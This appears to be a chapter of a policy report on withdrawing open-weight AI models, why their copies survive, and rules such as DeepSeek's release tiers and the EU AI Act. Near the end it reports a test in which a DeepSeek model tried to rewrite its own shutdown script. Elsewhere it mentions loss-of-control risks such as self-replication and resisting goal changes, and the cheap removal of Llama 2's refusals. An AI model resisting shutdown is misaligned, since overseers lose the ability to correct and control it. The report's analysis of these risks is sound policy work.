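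In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the model, included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. Stanford's David Thiel did not expect to eliminate the model, but PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* quotes his proposal that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download".

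Runway deleted its Hugging Face page on 29 August 2024. Two AI safety experts had been asking the companies involved why the image generator was still available, and they wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) that the removal seemed to be a response to their questions. But Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

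By then, the model was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in the previous month. It also remained on Civitai, another site for sharing models, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told the two experts that it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse.

When Runway's page was removed, some software that automatically fetched its settings from there stopped working. But Nair, a developer, explained on Hugging Face that anyone with a saved copy could carry on, and that others could point the software to a different copy. One such copy was on Hugging Face by 7 September. In November 2025, the download counter on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page read 2.36 million. If that counter covers one month, as the site's counters usually do, the copy was getting about two fifths of the traffic the original had received, more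 than a year after the removal.

### Removals in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into realistic speech, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, it announced that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). It also removed the largest version of the model. Someone had already uploaded a copy of that version on 4 September, and, according to a log on GitHub (2025), a community backup of the code dates from the same day.

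The page for one later copy, *vibevoice-models* on Hugging Face, claims that Microsoft's protections are part of the weights and therefore survive in the copy. It lists a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark among them. A watermark could help investigators even after the developer has lost control of a model, unless someone trains the watermark away. But the page also lists logging requests to detect abuse, which a file of weights can't do, so the claim is at least partly wrong.

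Civitai attempted a much larger removal in May 2025. Under pressure from payment processors, it banned models that imitate real people, most of them female celebrities. It deleted at least 50,000, but gave uploaders short notice first. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how hundreds of users organized on the chat service Discord to save the models, some using software that moved them to Hugging Face in batches. More than 5,000 turned up there under names like "Test model", and a separate website helped people find them.

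A less clear case from July 2026 is that of Mage-Flow, a small image generator whose release Microsoft (2026) dates to 22 July. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reported that the official pages had disappeared but gave no reason. An unmodified copy appeared on Hugging Face's *Mage-Flow* page, where the uploader noted that the original MIT license allows redistribution.

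### How providers take back a hosted model

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o much more easily in April 2025. It released the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later. Users didn't have to delete or install anything, because ChatGPT sent their next messages to the older model.

A government can use the same control. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). For those 19 days, the company's customers could not use the models, even for harmless work.

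In both cases, the withdrawal could be undone. It is therefore reasonable to withdraw a hosted model on fairly weak evidence, investigate, and restore it if the concern turns out to be wrong. Deleting the official page of an open-weight model is harder to justify, because it immediately inconveniences honest users while anyone who saved the model still has it.

Even when a developer withdraws a hosted model, users keep the answers they already have, including any harmful instructions or working attack code, and another developer may have used those answers to train a model.

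### Why copies survive

Recalls of cars or medicines work because the manufacturer can trace many of the items and the owners can't duplicate them. A downloaded model presents a different obstacle at each step of a recall.

1. *The developer deletes the official page.* This stops new downloads from that page. Copies on other pages, called mirrors, have their own addresses and owners, and the developer has to find each one and persuade the site to remove it.
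2. *Websites remove the mirrors.* People can still share the files by BitTorrent, which splits a file into pieces that users send directly to one another. Everyone who downloads the file can also supply it, so there is no central server to shut down. The file stays available as long as the people online have all the pieces between them.
3. *Platforms block the file automatically.* They can compute a fingerprint, or hash, of the original and reject any upload that matches. Changing a single weight changes the hash. Ordinary users do this without trying to evade anything, for example when they compress a model to fit a cheaper computer. MaziyarPanahi, in *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*, offers WizardLM-2 at several levels of compression, each with a different hash.
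4. *The developer tries to reach private copies.* The weights do not contact the developer for instructions, so no update can disable them, and a machine without an internet connection can run them indefinitely.
5. *A court or regulator orders people to delete their copies.* The order applies only where that authority has power, and officials would first have to learn who has a copy. Someone in another country may be breaking no law by keeping it.

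Deleting almost every copy of a published model isn't enough to withdraw it. Suppose that 1,000 people have a copy and that each, independently, has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. On average, ten copies remain, and the chance that none remain is about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who still has a copy can put the model back online.

Hash matching does work when people upload unchanged files. The 404 Media reporter got a list of deleted models from University of Zurich researchers and found the banned Civitai models on Hugging Face by looking them up on the archivists' website. Hugging Face could have used the hashes the same way to find and delete exact copies. It did not respond to 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the models.

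### What a withdrawal can still reduce

Removing a model from well-known sites probably reduces casual use, because most people don't have a server or the patience to look for a copy elsewhere. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and the known re-uploads were about a tenth of that. More copies may exist on private machines, but a teenager who wants to make a fake image of a classmate is more likely to search a popular site than join an archivists' chat group. So the share of harm that withdrawal prevents (r in the formula for the release decision) can be well above zero even when the share of copies it destroys is tiny.

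Withdrawing a model will be much less effective against a determined attacker than against a casual user, because someone prepared to spend months planning a serious attack can take an afternoon to look for a mirror. Publicity may also make a withdrawn model more attractive. OctoAI noticed a surge of interest in WizardLM-2 after its removal, from people who assumed it must be toxic.

Large companies will usually avoid a model they have no right to use, since their customers and lawyers may ask where it came from, but criminals will ignore the license. Meta's noncommercial license gave it some power over businesses that built products on LLaMA. A developer that expects to need this power has to choose the license before publication, because it gives the power up by publishing under Apache 2.0 or MIT.

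The largest models also need computers that few people own. In an essay summarized by 4o4 AI, Nathan Lambert estimated that serving a model with 8 trillion weights would take around 100 H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He offered this as a rough illustration. The chips' memory roughly supports his chip count, since 100 H100s hold 8,000 gigabytes, or one byte per weight. Cloud companies could refuse to run a withdrawn model of that size, but only if they knew what their customers were running.

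This is a weaker barrier for the models people can download today. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, would fill about 35 H100s at one byte per weight. WizardLM-2 8x22B, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up about 70 gigabytes and fits on one H100. An attacker needs the machines only during the attack. At Lambert's price, running the larger model for a week would cost $70,000, which is too much for most petty criminals but affordable for an organized gang or a government.

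### What the EU could order

Article 93 of the EU AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning products built on models. Withdrawal is any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is a measure that aims to get the system back from those using it, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definitions apply to models, a provider could meet its obligation by making a serious attempt to withdraw or recall a model, even if copies survived.

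An order to withdraw an open-weight model would require the provider to take down its own downloads and hosted versions in the EU. Hosting companies would probably drop the model too once the Commission had raised serious concerns about it, and European businesses would have a strong reason to stop using it.

Under a recall order, the provider could publish a warning, contact the customers it knew about and offer a safer replacement, but it could not disable copies that other people had downloaded. Article 93 applies to providers, so it gives the Commission no direct power over a person who runs an unchanged copy at home. The threat of a fine may do more good before publication, by giving developers another reason to test the model while they still control it.

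### When old models stop mattering

A model can stay available for decades after it stops being important. By May 2026, two years after its developers compared it to the best closed models, WizardLM-2 ranked 240th in weekly use on OpenRouter. ZXC172, who uploaded an archive copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, describes the model in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* as several major generations behind. People who want the most capable tool, including attackers, generally move on to newer models.

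Defenses can also improve. If a model is dangerous because it can find particular software flaws, each repaired flaw makes existing copies less useful to attackers. A withdrawal that slows the model's spread by even a month may give defenders time to fix the worst flaws. GPT-2 caused alarm in 2019, but hardly anyone would now think it worth withdrawing.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that a technically outdated model can still be harmful. It was almost two years old when Runway removed it, and Stanford researchers had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Someone who wants a fake sexual image of a real person needs only a model that is good enough for that purpose, so the existence of better image generators doesn't protect the victim. An old model with weak filters can even be more useful for this than a new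 one.

The danger from an old copy of a model fades fastest when an attacker has to beat a defense that keeps improving, as in much of cybersecurity, and more slowly when the ability needed to cause harm stays the same. If a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, an old copy would stay dangerous until society had better vaccines, detection or control over materials. Newer open-weight models might make that copy redundant before then, but only because they could give the same guidance.

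### Permanence as a benefit

Many users see the fact that open weights can't be revoked as a reason to choose them. Z.ai made this argument in June 2026, just after the US order cut off Anthropic's two models. In a statement reposted on Hacker News, it regretted the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" and presented its GLM-5.2 as an alternative to access that is "subject to revocation at any moment". Several users agreed, and one called the affair a reminder of how valuable openly licensed models are.

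Z.ai had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. On the day of the statement, it offered GLM-5.2 only to subscribers of its coding service, who could have lost access as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did. Its promise of permanence took effect on 16 June, when it published the weights.

The argument is still a good one, because a government order can cut off a hospital as suddenly as a provider's business decision can, and honest users far outnumber dangerous ones. Lambert adds that relying entirely on one private company to protect essential international infrastructure is "not a tenable equilibrium". Some people who protested the removal of WizardLM-2 compared it to attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which also spread beyond official control and which ordinary people now use every day.

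The comparison with encryption is weaker for models with dangerous abilities, because encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that could help make a virus threatens everyone else. In the same Hacker News discussion, a user who supported limits on high-end biology and chemistry argued that these limits would leave the overwhelming majority of uses unaffected and would not require a ban on open weights.

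Keeping a withdrawn model available also takes some effort from users. When the official pages for Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 disappeared, a researcher on a Hugging Face forum wrote that they had been in the middle of a project with the model. Another user found unofficial copies of four versions, totaling about 101 gigabytes, and advised backing them up immediately. Nobody could revoke the model, but users who had not saved the files now depended on other people's copies.

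## Rules for deciding whether weights may be published

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a summary of its risk policy and explained for the first time when it would keep a model's weights private. With such a general rule, outsiders can see in advance which test results the company thinks should decide whether weights are published, and can later compare its releases with what it promised.

The document may now be available only as saved copies. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), published by the news site 观察者网 on 4 December, reported that it had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and described it using files that other people had saved. The report gave no reason for the removal, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed it.

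### How DeepSeek sorts its models

DeepSeek distributes models as a hosted service and as downloadable weights, and the policy requires a separate approval for each. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that a model approved for the service does not automatically qualify for publication.

The company assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation covers deceiving large numbers of people or swaying important decision-makers. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists self-replication, deception and resistance to having its goals changed among the examples.

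For each risk, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The policy distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less useful once the weights are public, because someone who wants a deceptive model can train it to deceive.

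DeepSeek must also test every model it plans to publish with the service-level safeguards switched off, because anyone who downloads it would run it that way. This improves on testing only the hosted product. But switching off these safeguards leaves the refusal training in place, and press accounts of the policy don't mention tests with hostile fine-tuning. A model like gpt-oss-120b, which scored zero on questions about biological threats only because it refused to answer, could be placed in DeepSeek's lowest tier.

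The tiers come from comparing the new model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading models available only through a provider.

| Tier | Result in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and the ethics committee's approval |
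| L3 | Level with or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) has the fullest account of L2. DeepSeek is supposed to prefer safeguards that keep working after release, which favors data filtering over content filters. It also has to consider a staged release but doesn't have to carry one out.

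A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. The company bases its red lines on a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, the consultancy that has tested DeepSeek's models. The framework has five kinds of red line across the four areas. Each depends on who would use the model, where they would use it, and what it would enable them to do. This part of the policy concerns harm, not DeepSeek's position relative to its competitors.

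### One high score and three low ones

Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre in the other three areas. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Leading hosted model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 58 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 41 | 52 | 75 | L1 |
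| Harmful manipulation | 38 | 47 | 61 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 40 | 55 | L1 |

DeepSeek's rule would not let it publish the new model, because the company grades each area separately and ignores overall rankings. A rule based on overall ability would allow publication, since the model averages 45 and the best open scores average 49. According to ChinaTechNews, an L3 grade in any one area triggers the strictest condition. Grading by area is sensible, because anyone who downloads the model gets its hacking ability along with everything else.

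DeepSeek could still offer this model as a hosted service if its filters reduced the risk enough. To publish the weights, it would need to show a documented safety margin. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the options if DeepSeek decides that the remaining risk is unacceptable, which are to pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability. Suppose DeepSeek retrains the model on less security material and the cyber score falls to 66. The model is now L2, so the committee may approve it without that margin, although it still scores well above any model people can download.

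Now suppose DeepSeek leaves the model unchanged for six months. In that time a rival publishes weights that score 75 on cyberattacks, and the leading hosted models reach 88. DeepSeek's model is now L1 in all four areas, so DeepSeek can publish it after an ordinary assessment. The model is still as good at breaking into a power company's network as it was before. The power company may have improved its defenses in the meantime, but the tier doesn't depend on that.

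### How wide a margin has to be

DeepSeek has promised to document the L3 margin internally. It has not promised to publish the full analysis, and ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell a wide margin from a narrow one.

A good margin would have to allow for what testers missed and for what later training could add. Z.ai reports that further training multiplied GLM's ExploitBench score by about 2.2. If the red line on such a test were 60%, a model would need to score below 27% at release to stay under the line after a similar gain. This calculation is crude because scores don't rise in proportion to danger and few outsiders could repeat Z.ai's training, but it suggests that a margin of a few points would give little protection.

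An L3 model is, by definition, at least as capable as the leading hosted models. No L3 model can pass if the red line is at or below the level those models have reached, but most could pass easily if it is far above that level. Where the red lines are set therefore matters more than how the tiers are worded. When the Shanghai laboratory compared leading models with an earlier set of red lines in 2025, none had crossed any of them.

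### What each company compares its model with

Moonshot and Thinking Machines had already given reasons for publishing particular models. Their criteria differ from DeepSeek's, and OpenAI's biology threshold differs from all three.

| Rule | Comparison | Absolute limit | What can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, L1 | The strongest open-weight model | None set by the tier | Anyone publishing a stronger model |
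| DeepSeek, L2 and L3 | Open-weight and leading hosted models | The red lines | A move to a lower tier, or new red lines |
| Moonshot, for hacking | Closed models available for at least three months | None stated | Stronger hosted models |
| Thinking Machines | Existing open-weight models | None published | Stronger open models or better defenses |
| OpenAI's High threshold in biology | What a novice could otherwise do | Meaningful help with a known biological threat | Counting help that other models already give |

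Moonshot aims not to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability, but this standard is relative because it depends on what existing models can do. If a hosted model that could shut down a city's water supply by itself appeared in January, weights with the same ability could meet the standard in April. The objection to moving baselines applies fully to this rule.

The objection applies less to DeepSeek's L1, because a model qualifies only if it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. An L1 release can therefore never raise the maximum capability that people can download, and a series of L1 releases by DeepSeek would not steadily raise it, as releases under a rule allowing small increases would. L1 releases could still add to the total risk, since a weaker model may be cheaper to run or useful in combination with another. 程 reports that DeepSeek's assessors must record both a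 model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which partly addresses this concern. The main weakness is that a rival with no rule can raise the maximum for everyone.

Thinking Machines says it is "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It also wants to consider how ready defenders are, and to choose at each step the most open form of release that the evidence supports. Under this approach, a model held back today could become safe to publish once software makers have fixed the flaws it finds. That is a better reason for changing the decision than a competitor's release. The company admits it hasn't worked out how to measure readiness, how to allow for uncertainty or what should stop a release, but it has promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions.

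The same model can also get different grades on different tests. Under DeepSeek's rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be L1 on Moonshot's internal hacking test, where another open model beat it, but at least L2 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, where it did better than any earlier open model. A company that chooses its own tests can therefore influence its model's tier, even unintentionally.

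CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging the risk from Chinese AI by what the systems can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. This seems right for release decisions when the question is whether society can cope with an ability. Comparing a model with others is still useful for deciding whether withholding one more model would prevent much harm. DeepSeek's policy uses both approaches, but the comparison comes first and determines whether the company must do the red-line analysis.

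### The United States: a plan to collect evidence, then voluntary tests

The US government considered restrictions in 2024 and decided to wait. That July, the Commerce Department published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had ordered. The department found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence on marginal risk, develop thresholds and be ready to act if models crossed them.

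In January 2025, the department issued an export rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the controls. The department abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. By then, President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and in July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish weights.

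In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an analysis in Lawfare describes what followed as licensing in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic the same month. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes separate tests for open weights, such as tests after hostile fine-tuning.

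Thirty days is enough for many automated tests and some fine-tuning, but it is only about half as long as the laboratory sessions in the 2025 trial with novices. The government would have to rely on tests of the model alone or start testing much earlier.

The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 shows that officials can already assess a model without such an agreement if its developer hosts it before releasing the weights. Neither government could have required Moonshot to delay the release. A voluntary American framework also could not require a delay from a foreign developer that chooses not to take part.

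### The European Union: binding duties but no advance permission

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model has what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above the threshold.

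OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably below that figure. Its training took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, which comes to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations if each chip ran at roughly 10^15 operations a second. That speed is close to the chip's full rating for common 16-bit arithmetic, and real training runs are slower. The Act may therefore not have automatically required OpenAI to run a fine-tuning test on gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model with the most thorough published test of that kind.

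Above the threshold, the provider must evaluate the model, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for hosted and open-weight models. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so the provider decides whether its own tests are good enough. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, with fines and the recall powers described earlier.

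Providers can sign a voluntary code that fills in the details. DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match those in the code, so the company may have written its policy partly with European rules in mind. Under the code, signatories should also leave a safety margin for three problems that matter more with open weights: abilities that improve after the assessment, abilities that the tests failed to bring out, and safeguards that someone may remove.

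Like the abandoned American rule, one part of the code depends on which models are already public. A signatory doesn't have to meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights have been published. This is reasonable for each model on its own, because a thief would gain little that isn't already public. But it means one company's decision to publish can relax the security duties of many others.

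People who alter a published model mostly fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing the refusals from Llama 2 cost about $200 and used far less computation than that. Because almost nobody else has a legal duty to test for such changes, the original developer has to anticipate them in its own tests.

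### California, New York and Illinois

None of the three state laws appears to have a separate rule for open weights. Their main duties depend on the developer's size, with a revenue threshold of $500 million in California and New York.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, so it covers publishing weights. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This threshold doesn't depend on what competitors have released.

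SB 53 also allows a version of the reply that the data was already public, since a risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can get elsewhere in substantially similar form. The other source can't be another foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model, so a developer in California can't dismiss a risk by pointing to what people can learn from a rival's weights. This avoids the moving baseline, but the law doesn't specify whether a clear explanation assembled from twenty scattered papers is "substantially similar" to the papers.

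New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reporting rules treat open-weight and closed models alike, but they produce less information about open-weight models because developers can't monitor downloaded copies.

Unlike the other two, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit can expose a company that ignores its own framework, but it is less likely to help if the framework is weak. A yearly audit may also come months after a model's weights were published.

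### Who checks the developer

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who run the safety tests must be independent of those who manage releases. This helps, but the committee that weighs the results still includes teams with an interest in launching the product. 刘 doubts that companies will enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with profit.

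Internal rules can also fail without bad intent, as when Microsoft's WizardLM researchers missed a required test. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a company followed its rules. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report by the European think tank CFG, notes that Meta published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta may have done the assessment privately, since it did not promise in the framework to disclose it.

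DeepSeek has promised somewhat more. With each release, it intends to publish a model card that confirms it applied the policy, summarizes the test results and gives its reasons for publication. The policy is so new that there is no public record yet of a decision under it. The first L2 or L3 model card will show whether the reasons are detailed enough for an outsider to dispute.

DeepSeek did at least commission an outside assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 from the consultancy Concordia AI, which published its unflattering findings on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards, compared with 12% with them on. A downloaded copy runs without those safeguards, so testing only the hosted service would have greatly understated how often it does this.

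This was still a limited check. The findings came out more than three months after the model version they covered, if the model's number is a date, as DeepSeek's version numbers often are. Concordia AI also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, so a tester with no part in it would be better placed to question where the lines are.

A government can require testing from companies in its jurisdiction and see results they would prefer to keep private. It can also act on political motives, which is one reason to publish the criteria in advance. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would give governments this role.

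### When one developer waits and another publishes

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 the same month, and CFG points out that R1 outscored Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. CFG acknowledges that those benchmarks don't measure danger. R1 may therefore have been less useful than Opus 4 for building a weapon, but nothing prevented it from being more useful. CFG concludes that a model one company considers too dangerous to release "can be freely published by another with minimal evaluation".

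The cautious developer does more good the further behind its rivals are. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm evenly over two years, and a rival will publish an equally dangerous one in four months. Withholding the first model then prevents four months of harm out of 24, so m, the share of the harm that is new, is about 0.17. In the invented example used for the release formula, testing first is better than publishing at once only when m is above almost exactly this value. If the rival is a year behind, m is 0.5 and testing first is clearly better.

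The calculation assumes that the rival will publish regardless of what the first developer does. Relative rules make that less likely. If several companies used DeepSeek's tiers and one of them published a strong L2 model, slightly weaker models that the others were holding back would drop to L1, and the first company would have contributed to their release. If it waited, the other companies' rules would stay strict.

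A model's level also depends on how quickly closed developers advance. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January to work on safeguards. If delays like this slow the leading hosted models while DeepSeek keeps improving, DeepSeek's models will reach L3 sooner and need a documented margin. If the hosted companies speed up, the same models will be L2.

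Some Chinese developers are becoming more cautious without a common rule. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. But a single capable developer without such a policy could publish a stronger model, which would become the new baseline under DeepSeek's tiers.
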